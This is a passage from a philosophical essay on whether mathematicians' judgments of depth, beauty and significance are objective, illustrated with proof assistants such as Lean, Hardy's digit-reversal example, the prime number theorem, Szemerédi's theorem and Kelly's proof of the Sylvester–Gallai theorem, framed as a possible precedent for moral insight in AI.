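# Judgments of depth, beauty and significance in mathematics, and whether they are a precedent for moral insight in AI

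## What does a proof checker leave undecided?

Mathematicians judge a theorem by more than whether it is true. They also judge which results are deep, which proofs they admire, and which problems deserve years of work. Mathematical taste is the ability to judge well which problems, definitions, results and proofs are worth having. Philosophers have long asked whether such judgments are matters of fact or only of preference. The question has mattered more in practice since computers began to check proofs and, more recently, to find them. A computer can now establish with near certainty that a proof is correct, but it is far less clear what could establish that the theorem was worth proving. Moral judgments raise a similar difficulty, and philosophers often compare mathematics and morality because neither seems testable by observation or experiment.

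### Proofs and proof assistants

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians adopt as a starting point, without proof. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by rules of logic from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and a theorem is the statement at the end of such a chain. A conjecture is a statement that someone has put forward as probably true but nobody has yet proved. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers, was a conjecture until November 2026. In that month, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), software confirmed a proof that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's AI model Claude.

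Most published proofs are prose. Authors skip steps that they expect a colleague to fill in, and referees look for mistakes by reading. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written out in full in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013; Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) lists Coq, Isabelle and Mizar among the others. According to the article, such software addresses a problem of trust. No mathematician can verify every result that new work depends on, so people tend to rely on authors they know and journals they respect.

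To use Lean, a mathematician writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language and then builds the proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that produce steps automatically. The result goes to the kernel, a minimal piece of code that, according to Lean's reference manual, only checks proofs. Even if a tactic has bugs or an AI system wrote the whole argument, a sound kernel will reject any invalid step. When the kernel accepts the proof, a double check mark appears beside the theorem. A further command lists the axioms behind the proof, which should include nothing beyond three standard ones. Any gap marked with the placeholder "sorry" appears in that list as an extra axiom.

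The check mark therefore means that this formal statement follows from these definitions and axioms. Lean's manual distinguishes this from whether the statement means what its author intended. Even the strictest procedure in the manual, which rebuilds a suspect proof in isolation and compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement, relies on that copy being free of human error. If an author carelessly defined "prime" so that every odd number counted, Lean would accept a valid proof that there are infinitely many "primes", but the proof would not be about primes.

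A proof checker also leaves a theorem's worth undecided. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that journal papers are judged on whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean has no bearing on the second question. Lean will certify even a trivial statement, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Hardy's reversal example

Kontorovich's sum is too trivial to be a hard case. Hardy, in *A Mathematician’s Apology*, an essay of 1940 on the value of pure mathematics, chose a better one. Take the numbers 8712 and 9801. Each is a multiple of the number that results from writing its digits backwards:

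8712 = 4 × 2178  
9801 = 9 × 1089

No other four-digit number has this property. The claim needs two conditions that Hardy didn't state. The multiplier must be greater than one, since a palindrome such as 1221 is one times its own reversal, and the number must not end in zero, since 1010 is ten times 0101. *A031877*, in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, excludes both kinds, and Stevens's companion entry, *A118959*, lists the numbers ending in zero that would otherwise qualify. A human reader supplies these conditions without noticing, but anyone who wanted Lean to check Hardy's claim would have to write them down.

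The proof is elementary. Let the smaller number have digits p, q, r and s, so that the larger has digits s, r, q and p, and let k be the multiplier. Since both numbers have four digits, k is between 2 and 9. Comparing the first digits shows that s is at least k × p and less than k × (p + 1). Comparing the last digits shows that k × s ends in p.

If k is 5 or more, then p must be 1, because k × p cannot exceed 9, and so k × s ends in 1. No multiple of 5, 6 or 8 ends in 1. If k = 7, then s would have to be 3, but s is at least 7. That leaves k = 9, with s = 9. Checking the possible values of p for k = 2, 3 and 4 in the same way leaves only k = 4, with p = 2 and s = 8. ProofWiki's *Ratio of Number to Reversal which is Multiple* uses this comparison of first and last digits to show that the multiplier is always 4 or 9, however long the number.

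The middle digits then follow from a line of algebra. With k = 4,

4 × (2008 + 100q + 10r) = 8002 + 100r + 10q,

which reduces to 13q + 1 = 2r. The only digits that satisfy it are q = 1 and r = 7, and the smaller number is 2178. With k = 9 the corresponding equation is 89q + 8 = r, so q = 0 and r = 8, and the smaller number is 1089.

Even this much reasoning is unnecessary, because a machine can try all 9,000 four-digit numbers. Cut the Knot's *Hardy's Example of Non-Serious Theorems* quotes a writer who did so on an Apple IIc, a 1980s home computer. Lean also has a tactic that settles suitable statements by calculation.

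Hardy accepted the fact but thought it fit for puzzle columns, and called the proofs "neither difficult nor interesting—merely a little tiresome". Alexander Bogomolny, who ran Cut the Knot, agreed with him about a half-page proof of a more general version, which he found short but not illuminating. The algebra above suggests why. Each step is easy to follow, but the answer seems to come from the arithmetic of base ten, and the proof doesn't help a reader prove anything else.

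Hardy set against this the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, whose proof he took from Euclid. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Suppose that the primes came to an end, and that P were the last. Multiply them all together and add 1:

Q = (2 × 3 × 5 × … × P) + 1

Dividing Q by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime, so the list is missing a prime, which contradicts the assumption that it was complete. Q need not be prime itself. If the list stopped at 13, Q would be 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and both of those primes would be missing from the list.

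This proof is as short as the other one, and a stranger to mathematics can follow both, but Hardy saw a difference in what they contain. A search could settle the reversal claim, while no search through the numbers could settle Euclid's, so his proof has to supply an idea that covers infinitely many cases at once. Euclid's theorem is also about primes, which multiply together to give every other whole number above 1, as in 666 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 37. Hardy called a theorem serious if it contains significant ideas, and he expected a significant idea to recur in many mathematical constructions and in proofs of many different kinds. He admitted that this was vague, and he thought that recognising such ideas takes years of familiarity with mathematics.

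Lean doesn't measure any of this. The Simons Foundation illustrates its article with a Lean proof of Euclid's theorem, and a Lean proof of the reversal fact would get the same check mark.

Not everyone has accepted Hardy's verdict that the reversal fact admits no significant generalisation. Mathematicians have since generalised it. Sloane's *2178 and All That* treats reversals in other number bases, works out which multipliers are possible in every base up to 100, and studies a family of graphs (networks of points and arrows) that encode the solutions. Sloane called the graphs interesting and their structure poorly understood. Whether this refutes Hardy depends on what "significant" means. By Hardy's own standard, the graphs would have to matter to other kinds of mathematics, and a theory of reversals in every base is still a theory of reversals. His verdict probably stands, though a link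 to some distant field could overturn it. A proof checker could not resolve the disagreement, because the two men accept the same theorems.

### The judgments that remain

Hardy used the word "serious" to cover several qualities. After a checker accepts a proof, different kinds of judgment about the result remain open, and a result can do well on one and badly on another.

Mathematicians call a result deep when it rests on, or reveals, structure far below what its statement shows. Significance is how much a problem or result matters to the rest of mathematics. Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, points out in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that there is no limit to the number of correct but insignificant theorems. A machine could prove that the square of any multiple of 2 is a multiple of 4, then that the square of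 any multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9, and so on for ever. Each proof would be new in a sense but would repeat the same elementary idea.

Beauty and explanatory power mostly concern proofs. Hardy admired the boldness of Euclid's argument by contradiction, because a chess player may offer to sacrifice a piece but the mathematician offers the whole game. An explanatory proof shows why its theorem is true, not only that it is. Mathematicians keep finding new proofs of theorems they have already proved, though one proof of each would be enough if only correctness mattered. Carl Friedrich Gauss gave six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a result in number theory, according to the annotated edition of Hardy's essay. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) counts why mathematicians reprove theorems, and what virtues proofs have besides correctness,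 among the main questions of a growing branch of philosophy.

Definitions need judgment too, because a checker works from whatever definitions it receives. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh revives an observation by Edward Huntington, an early twentieth-century American mathematician. Huntington's axioms for an algebra used only a few basic symbols, and he added ∨ by defining a ∨ b as short for (a′b′)′. The axioms determine that a(b ∨ c) equals ab ∨ ac, but they don't require anyone to ask what it equals or to give (a′b′)′ a name.

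How much the choice matters is plain from another of Venkatesh's examples. A group is one of the basic structures of algebra: a collection with an operation that can be undone, as subtraction undoes addition. Textbooks define it by a few short axioms. William McCune used theorem-proving software to show that a single equation does the same work:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The two definitions apply to exactly the same structures, so there is no logical reason to prefer either. Venkatesh, a number theorist, writes that he could never use the equation in his course on the subject.

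Finally, a proof checker leaves undecided which conjectures are worth pursuing. A conjecture can direct decades of work, and that work may be wasted if the conjecture is a bad one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement before anyone had a proof. Lean could check that the statement was well formed, but mathematicians already took its importance for granted on other grounds.

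### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Each of these is an unverifiable evaluation, meaning a judgment of quality for which no agreed procedure gives the right answer when someone makes it. "Unverifiable" is ambiguous, because there are at least three reasons why no such procedure might exist.

One possibility is that some mathematics really is deeper than other mathematics, but there is no agreed test for it. Before thermometers, people compared temperatures by touch and sometimes disagreed about which of two baths was hotter, even though there was a right answer. If depth is like this, experienced mathematicians may be detecting something real by a skill they cannot explain, and someone might one day devise a test for depth.

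The evidence for a judgment of value may also arrive late. In delayed vindication, later events that the judge could not yet see confirm the judgment. For example, calling an idea fruitful is partly a forecast that it will lead to further valuable mathematics, and that forecast can come true. The Greek proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2 led, on Hardy's account, to a new theory of proportion, which anticipated the modern treatment of irrational numbers. Yates remarks that many mathematical ideas showed their importance only after decades.

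There may also be no fact about whether a proof is beautiful. Someone who prefers tea to coffee has not made a mistake. If mathematical beauty is like this, later generations may come to admire a proof that earlier ones disliked, but they cannot discover that the earlier ones were wrong. Agreement among experts does not rule this out, because mathematicians might agree as a result of having had similar teachers rather than because they all see the same fact.

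The answer could differ between qualities. Later evidence might bear on a result's significance, while its beauty might be a matter of preference. The answer could also differ between mathematics and morals, and any argument from one to the other depends on which answer fits each.

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Torturing someone for fun, for example, would be wrong even if everybody approved. Naturalist realists think moral facts are of a kind that science could study, such as facts about what makes lives go well. Non-naturalist realists think moral facts are independent of anyone's attitudes and cannot be reduced to facts of natural science, so they have to explain how anyone could know them. Mathematics is a popular comparison, since numbers do not seem to be part of the natural world either. Anti-realists deny that there are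 moral facts independent of attitudes. Some hold that moral claims express feelings or commitments, others that moral claims try to state facts and always fail, and others that moral truths exist but depend on what people value. For a realist, a moral claim may be unverifiable only because a test is missing or the evidence has not yet arrived, whereas most anti-realists think there is no independent fact for the evidence to reveal.

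AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and they may also become good at judging which theorems are worth proving. Which of these abilities would be the better precedent for expecting moral insight from AI?

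## What makes a theorem deep, and is depth a fact about it?

Mathematicians have used the word "deep" as praise for about two centuries. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, traced it to Gauss's work on number theory. Gauss's successors agreed that parts of that work were deep, because of the structure they saw beneath it. French mathematicians, who were more interested in particular problems, used the word less readily. It is now common everywhere. *On the Depth of Szemerédi’s Theorem* (Arana, 2014) counts more than a hundred articles in a single journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, that have used it since the 1920s.

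The meaning of the word is less clear. UC Irvine's *Mathematical Depth Workshop* (2014) invited mathematicians, philosophers and a physicist to discuss examples that people usually call deep, or not deep. A special issue of *Philosophia Mathematica* followed in 2015 and closed with its editors' review of the results, *Afterword to Special Issue on Mathematical Depth* (Ernst, Heis and colleagues, 2015). Cheng (2020) reports in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* that five features had the most support. A deep theorem may connect fields that seemed unrelated, need concepts that its statement doesn't mention, reveal order in chaos, organise or explain other results, or transform a field. Nobody offered a deep theorem that lacked all five, but this is weak evidence that the list captures depth, since so broad a list would also fit many theorems that no one calls deep.

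### Hardy's layers

Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ideas lower down and usually harder to grasp. He thought the Greek theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational was deeper than Euclid's theorem about primes, because the idea of an irrational number lies below that of a whole number. He didn't think depth was the same as difficulty, because no modern mathematician finds the Greek theorem difficult.

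The picture needs a rule for deciding which layer is lower. One possible rule is that an idea lies below the ideas used to define it. Mathematicians define irrational numbers using fractions, and fractions using whole numbers. But then every theorem about irrational numbers would be deeper than Euclid's, even the theorem that √2 + 1 is irrational, which follows in one line from the irrationality of √2 (if √2 + 1 were a fraction, subtracting 1 would make √2 a fraction too). Cheng also reports a different verdict on Hardy's own example. The ancients regarded the irrationality of √2 as deep, but today it perhaps looks too simple. Either the theorem is as deep as ever and has become familiar, or a theorem can become less deep over time.

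### The prime number theorem

The layers would be less metaphorical if they matched the tools that a proof needs. Hardy called the prime number theorem deep because its proof uses "the most powerful methods of the modern theory of functions". Alasdair Urquhart's *Mathematical Depth* (2015), in the special issue, includes this remark in a survey of what mathematicians have said about depth. Davis (2015) picked it out in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

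The prime number theorem describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let ln x be the natural logarithm of x. As x grows, the ratio of π(x) to x/ln x approaches 1. When x is a million, π(x) is 78,498 and x/ln x is about 72,382, so the ratio is about 1.08. When x is a billion, the ratio is about 1.05.

Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved this independently in 1896. They used the Riemann zeta function, which is both a sum over all whole numbers and a product over all primes:

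1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The two sides agree because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin studied the primes by letting s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The function becomes infinite at s = 1, which produces the estimate x/ln x. They showed that the function is not zero at any other point with real part 1. Such a zero would make the count of primes swing around the estimate by amounts as large as the estimate.

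In 1949 Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg published proofs of the prime number theorem that use no complex analysis. They start from Selberg's formula, in which the sum of (ln p)² over every prime p up to x, plus the sum of ln p × ln q over every product pq of two primes up to x, equals 2x ln x with a comparatively small error. The formula alone would allow primes to be too common in some ranges if products of two primes were too rare there, and the rest of the argument rules this out. Such proofs are called "elementary" because of their tools, but they are usually harder to follow than the older ones.

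In a 1921 lecture, Hardy said that an elementary proof of the prime number theorem would show that mathematicians were wrong about which theorems lie deep, and that they would have to rewrite the books. He died in 1947, two years before such a proof appeared, and Davis thinks one can only speculate about whether he would have changed his mind. If a theorem is deep only when nobody could prove it without powerful methods, then the prime number theorem had always been shallow, rather than becoming shallower in 1949, and Hardy was mistaken about it.

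Mathematicians did not rewrite the books, and Davis notes an argument that the classical proof is still in many ways the more interesting one. There is also a mathematical reason to resist the conclusion. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that the zeta function has no zeros with real part 1, and deriving either from the other is much easier than proving one from scratch. Erdős and Selberg had therefore also found an elementary way to prove a fact about a complex function. The connection between the primes and the function holds whichever proof anyone prefers. If the theorem is deep because of that connection, the new proofs did not change its depth, and Hardy's powerful methods were a sign of depth rather than its source.

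*Math Depth/Maddy*, a later post to the mailing list, objects to any emphasis on methods. The writer explains that mathematicians like a solution that uses heavy machinery because they expect the machinery to solve further problems. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of axioms for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The writer values this theorem only for its information content, regardless of how hard or deep the proof is, but admits that it isn't clear how to apply that standard across mathematics.

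### Measuring depth with logic

Logic offers measures that don't depend on anyone's impression of a proof. Given all the usual axioms, every theorem follows from every other, because each follows from the axioms alone. In reverse mathematics, logicians therefore start from a deliberately weak set of axioms, the base theory, and work out what they must add to prove a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) describes the method. To show that a theorem needs an axiom, a logician assumes the theorem and derives the axiom from it. Euclid's parallel postulate is an early example. Given the rest of ordinary geometry, it is equivalent to the claim that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles.

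John Stillwell, a mathematician who spoke at the workshop, has suggested that logic might order some theorems by depth in this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Reverse Mathematics’ Illuminates Why Hard Problems Are Hard* (2025), researchers have also used the method to show that theorems which look quite different are logically equivalent.

Once the base theory is fixed, a theorem's logical strength is as objective as anything in mathematics, and no new proof can change it. But ranking theorems by strength would make the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem deeper than the prime number theorem, and hardly any mathematician would agree. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which students meet in a first course on analysis, states that any infinite sequence of numbers between two fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges to a limit. Proving it requires an axiom well beyond the usual base theory,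 whereas the prime number theorem needs only a weak form of arithmetic.

Another possibility is that a theorem is deep if its statement is short but even its shortest proof is long. A theorem about draughts is a counterexample. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Computers spent many years searching through positions to prove this, and no short proof is known. The result is impressive, but the proof is long because it has to check so many cases, not because of any underlying idea.

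Length also depends on the language of the proof, because a good definition can replace pages of symbols. Chow (2015), replying to Davis, drew on this to propose that depth is relative to a prover with little time and memory but a great capacity for abbreviation. A theorem is deep for that prover if the prover cannot find a proof within its limits but could check one, and if every proof it could check relies heavily on abbreviations. The draughts result would not be deep in this sense if no set of definitions made its proof short enough for the prover to check. Chow admitted that he saw no good way to make the vague parts precise. Urban (2015), in the same discussion, described software that compresses proofs by introducing definitions. He warned that insisting on the shortest proof would probably lead to measures too inefficient to use.

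### Szemerédi's theorem

Arana started from a theorem that mathematicians already agree is deep, and asked what its depth could consist in. He borrows his explanation of the theorem from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who describes it as a one-player game. The player tries to choose as many whole numbers as possible between 1 and some limit N, and loses as soon as the chosen numbers include an arithmetic progression of a given length. An arithmetic progression is a list of numbers that goes up in equal steps, such as 2, 7, 12, 17.

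Suppose the forbidden length is three. From the numbers 1 to 9, a player can safely choose at most five (56 per cent), for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9. From the numbers 1 to 30, the maximum is twelve (40 per cent). By Szemerédi's theorem, this share eventually falls below any percentage, however small, whatever the forbidden length. If the length is 23, for example, there is some N, perhaps enormous, for which no player can safely choose even 0.1 per cent of the numbers from 1 to N.

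Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured this in 1936. Klaus Roth proved the case of length three in 1952, and Endre Szemerédi proved the whole conjecture in 1975. His result implies an older theorem of Bartel van der Waerden. If someone paints the numbers from 1 to N in h colours, at least one colour covers at least 1/h of them. For large enough N, Szemerédi's theorem then guarantees a long progression in that colour. Erdős had offered $1,000 for a proof, which colleagues told him was too little for the work involved.

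Arana asks whether an account of depth can avoid vagueness, give the same verdicts over time, and not depend on our particular interests or human limitations. One view he considers is that the talent of the people who worked on a theorem is a sign of its depth. Four winners of the Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics, contributed to the theorem he discusses. But a mathematician's reputation is a fact about society, and great mathematicians also prove minor results.

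In other accounts, a theorem's depth depends on its proof. The number theorist Daniel Shanks suggested that a deep theorem is one whose proof takes a great deal of work, which may be because it is long or difficult, or because it draws on branches of mathematics that seem irrelevant. Szemerédi's proof was so intricate that he printed a flow chart with it. Arana objects that Shanks has combined properties that need not occur together. For example, Hillel Furstenberg used topology, which studies properties such as continuity, to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His proof uses a distant field but is short and easy.

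Szemerédi's theorem also has several proofs. Szemerédi used combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, while Gowers used Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. If one proof from a distant field is enough to make a theorem deep, anyone could make a theorem deep by adding an irrelevant calculation to an ordinary proof. Requiring every proof to be laborious would mean that a theorem could stop being deep when someone found an easy one. The same problem arose with the prime number theorem in 1949.

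A theorem may be deep because it has important consequences. Ben Green and Terence Tao, for example, used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length, and a lemma from Szemerédi's proof became a standard tool in computer science. Every theorem has endless trivial consequences, so only the important ones can count, and importance changes over time. Nineteenth-century textbooks were full of results about conic sections (curves such as ellipses) that algebraic geometry has since absorbed. Arana concludes that depth of this kind is only as objective as judgments of importance.

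The view that best fits Szemerédi's own comments is that the theorem finds order in chaos. The player may choose numbers in any way, yet orderly patterns appear. Arana tries to state this exactly. In his version, a theorem is deep if S, a measure of the order that a statement expresses, is much smaller for its premises than for its conclusion. He doesn't know how to define S, and a counterexample suggests that no definition would be enough. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and a modular form is a highly symmetrical function. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved that a large class of elliptic curves come from modular forms, and others later extended this to every elliptic curve whose coefficients are whole numbers or fractions. An earlier theorem of Martin Eichler and Goro Shimura goes in the other direction, from modular forms to elliptic curves. Mathematicians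 regard both theorems as deep. But elliptic curves and modular forms cannot each be much more orderly than the other, so at most one of the theorems would count as deep under this definition.

### Links and explanations

Wiles's theorem is deep, if anything is, because it joins two subjects. Tao has compared the various proofs of Szemerédi's theorem to a Rosetta Stone, since mathematicians can use them to translate knowledge from one field into another. Such translation is a better test of depth than the number of fields connected. Furstenberg's proof connects primes with topology, but the connection is weak if topologists learn nothing about primes from it that they can use elsewhere. Arana adds that it is hard to count a theorem's proofs, because nobody has a settled criterion for when two proofs are really different.

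Cheng applies a similar idea to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent and suitably specified system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. He attributes the theorem's depth to its influence, its fruitfulness and its unity, meaning that it connects apparently separate fields. Gödel's undecidable statement looked artificial because it concerned the axioms rather than ordinary numbers. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a natural statement of combinatorics that the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot settle either. Their statement later turned out to be equivalent to one about what those axioms can prove. Cheng takes the equivalence as evidence that combinatorics and logic are closer than they seemed.

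An unexpected link between facts may also explain them. Lange (2015) argues in *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* that one proof can be deeper than another because it explains more deeply why the theorem holds. If two seemingly unrelated facts resemble each other, identifying a structure common to both can show that the resemblance is no coincidence, which separate explanations cannot do.

Ernst Kummer's work in the 1840s shows what such a structure can look like, and Michel (2024), in *Mathematics and ‘Depth’*, calls it a paradigm of depth. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way. If one also admits numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, this fails:

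6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

None of these factors breaks down further within the system. Kummer introduced "ideal" factors that are not numbers in the system. In modern terms, 2 is P × P, 3 is Q × R, and the factors on the right are P × Q and P × R. Both products contain the same four ideal factors, grouped differently. The two factorisations no longer look like an accident, and factorisation into ideal factors is unique.

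This fits Hardy's image of layers better than his own example did. But there must be more to depth than explanation. It is easy to explain why the sum of two even numbers is even, and nobody calls that fact deep. Mathematicians also called Szemerédi's theorem deep straight away, based on a proof complicated enough to need a flow chart. They may have expected a better explanation to follow, or been responding to something else.

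### Maddy's case for objectivity

Penelope Maddy, a philosopher who helped organise the workshop, thinks that depth is objective and determines which concepts and axioms mathematicians ought to adopt. Her argument, which Leng sets out in *Critical Review of Penelope Maddy, Defending the Axioms*, concerns set theory, the study of collections. The standard axioms for sets neither prove nor refute some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, in the sense that no infinite list could include every real number, and the hypothesis states that no collection has a size in between. Anyone who wants to settle it needs a further axiom.

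Set theorists defend new axioms by pointing to what the axioms make possible, such as unifying different areas or explaining known results. Maddy notices that they argue as if one extension of set theory could be right, rather than one consistent option among many, and she thinks they are entitled to. Logic permits endless concepts, but only some of them pick out what she calls "a mathematically rich vein within the indiscriminate network of logical possibilities". The concept of a group is an example. Mathematicians first used groups to study which equations they could solve, and later found that the same concept described symmetry. Deciding to admire some other consistent definition would not have made it as useful.

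A useful axiom might still be false. Leng asks why the truth about sets could not simply be messy. Maddy replies that this worry assumes sets exist independently of mathematical methods. Under the view she calls Thin Realism, sets just are the things that deep set theory describes, so there is no gap between depth and truth. She considers Arealism, the view that pure mathematics does not aim to find truths, equally acceptable. Depth guides mathematicians in the same way on either view, so one can accept that depth is objective without believing that sets exist.

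### Depth for whom?

Critics reply that depth depends on who is judging. Cheng points out that logicians may find Gödel's theorem influential while mathematicians with no interest in foundations do not. He concludes that depth belongs to the practice around a theorem, and suggests that a committee of leading scholars in the field could judge it. Such a committee would record expert opinion reliably enough, but it wouldn't show whether the experts were detecting a fact about the theorem. Some of Maddy's critics imagine a community that values deep connections as much as ours does but prefers the weakest axioms that will support them. Its members would reject the powerful new axioms that Maddy's argument favours, and it is hard to see what fact about depth they would have missed.

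The history of mathematics may not settle the matter either. *History of mathematics and profound mathematical results* (Crocco, 2024) describes a disagreement between two French philosophers. Gilles-Gaston Granger thought that mathematicians who solve the same problem in different styles are bound to arrive at the same structures. Michel thought that mathematicians explore an open range of possibilities, and that the path they take looks necessary only in retrospect. If Michel is right, a concept such as a group may seem inevitable partly because mathematicians have spent so long building on it.

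Chow's definition makes depth relative to a prover's abilities. This is compatible with objectivity, just as it is a fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, although it is much safer for people. Making depth relative to interests is a more serious threat to objectivity, since two people with the same abilities and the same theorems could disagree without either making a mistake. Maddy answers that mathematical interests can themselves be corrected, because a community that pursued an unfruitful concept would find little, whatever it had hoped for. Her answer works well against arbitrary interests but less well against the frugal community, which would find plenty. Leng notes that Maddy herself allows that the verdict could change if mathematicians found equally attractive but incompatible ways to extend set theory.

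### Which accounts pass?

If depth is an objective property of a theorem, a new proof should not change it, and competent judges who have not influenced one another should tend to agree about it. To count as depth, the property should also at least rank the prime number theorem above the draughts result.

Logical strength, as a measure of depth, passes the tests of stability and agreement but ranks theorems wrongly. The same is true of the length of the shortest proof, provided everyone uses the same formal language. The talent of the provers fails almost every test. The use of powerful methods fails the stability test if it is judged by the known proofs.

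However, any account of depth based on proofs can be restated to cover all possible proofs, including undiscovered ones. Finding an easier proof then changes what mathematicians know about a theorem's depth, but not the depth itself. If depth means requiring powerful methods, a single undiscovered elementary proof would make a theorem shallow. Accounts based on links or explanations avoid this problem. If a theorem is deep because some possible proof reveals a hidden structure, it is deep whatever other proofs exist. By this standard the prime number theorem was deep before it was first proved in 1896, and remained deep after elementary proofs were published in 1949.

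Agreement is harder to establish, since mathematicians with similar teachers are not independent judges. Gray's history comes closer to comparing separate traditions, with mixed results. French mathematicians could follow the same proofs as Gauss's successors but did not use the word "deep". They may have seen the structure but cared about it less.

The objective part of depth is probably limited to which connections exist. It is a fact that the primes are connected to the zeta function, and that Kummer's factors account for both ways of factoring 6. How much such connections should count is a further judgment. A mathematician who found complex analysis dull could accept every fact about the zeta function and still deny that the prime number theorem is deep. Maddy could point to the theorems the mathematician would miss because of this attitude, but she could not refute the attitude with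 a theorem.

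## Is mathematical beauty in the proof or in the mind?

It is harder to argue that beauty is objective than that depth is, because a mathematician who finds complex analysis dull will miss some theorems as a result, while one who finds Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ugly may not miss anything. Calling a proof beautiful could describe the proof or report the pleasure of reading it.

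*Reflecting on beauty* (2024) argues that mathematicians seldom choose a subject for its applications, and that the hope of a beautiful result or an elegant proof often motivates their research. But they use the word "beautiful" sparingly in everyday discussion. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) searched 1.83 million words from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. They found "simple proof" 223 times, "elegant proof" 36 times and "beautiful proof" 23 times.

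### Hardy and Rota

Hardy found unexpectedness, inevitability and economy in the proofs he most admired. Euclid's proof has all three. Few people would guess that it helps to multiply the primes together and add 1, but the conclusion is inescapable once they do, and the argument needs nothing more advanced than division. A proof can be both surprising and inevitable because the reader doesn't see the step coming but afterwards sees that it had to work. Hardy disliked proofs that split into many cases, as the proof about reversed numbers does. He took beauty to be a property of the mathematics itself, and thought that ugly mathematics had no permanent place in the world.

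In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty*, Gian-Carlo Rota (1997), who taught mathematics and philosophy at MIT, tried to work out what mathematicians mean by "beauty". He didn't think surprise was enough to make a result beautiful. His example was John Milnor's 1956 discovery of seven-dimensional spheres that have the same overall shape as the ordinary one but on which calculus works differently. The discovery astonished mathematicians, but Rota claimed that it never occurred to anyone to call it beautiful. The example is shaky, because another mathematician, Michael Monastyrsky, later described Milnor's construction as beautiful.

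Rota thought that mathematicians call a proof beautiful when it enlightens them. Understanding a proof usually takes long and painful effort, but they remember the main idea as if it had come in an instant, which Rota called the light-bulb mistake. He thought that talk of beauty was "a copout" that let mathematicians avoid asking what enlightenment is. He suggested that they prefer the word "beauty" because they dislike concepts that, like enlightenment, come in degrees.

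*Mathematical Beauty, Understanding, and Discovery* (2015) objects that Rota never explained what he meant by "enlightening". It proposes that a proof or theorem is beautiful when it provides understanding, and that this sense of beauty can help mathematicians choose which hypotheses to pursue.

### A proof about points and lines

The criteria are easier to assess with a complete example. Suppose someone marks a finite number of points on a sheet of paper, not all on one straight line. The Sylvester–Gallai theorem states that some line passes through exactly two of them. The conclusion fails for an infinite grid of points, where every line through two points passes through infinitely many others. James Joseph Sylvester posed the problem in 1893, but the first proofs appeared in the 1940s.

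L. M. Kelly found a very short proof. Kelly considered every line through at least two of the marked points, and the distance from each line to every marked point not on it. There are finitely many of these distances, so one is the smallest (if several tie, any of them will do). Let P and L be the point and line separated by this distance. Kelly claimed that L passes through exactly two of the marked points.

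Suppose L passes through three or more marked points. Let Q be the place on L closest to P. At least two of the marked points on L must lie on the same side of Q, if a point at Q counts as on both sides. Let A be the one nearer to Q and B the one further away. Then A is closer to the line through P and B than P is to L, which is impossible, because the distance from P to L was the smallest. For example, if P is 3 cm above Q, and A and B are 1 cm and 4 cm to the right of Q, then A is only 1.8 cm from the line through P and B.

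Hardy's criteria fit this proof well. The theorem doesn't mention distance, so it is surprising that measuring it helps. Once P and L are chosen, a single comparison finishes the argument. Rota's account fits too, since a reader who draws the picture can see why a third point on the line would always produce a smaller distance.

Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler called the proof "simply the best" and included it in *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. But the geometer H. S. M. Coxeter compared its use of distance to cracking an almond with a sledgehammer, because the theorem is only about which points lie on which lines. His own proof uses only the order of points along lines.

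### Polls and ratings

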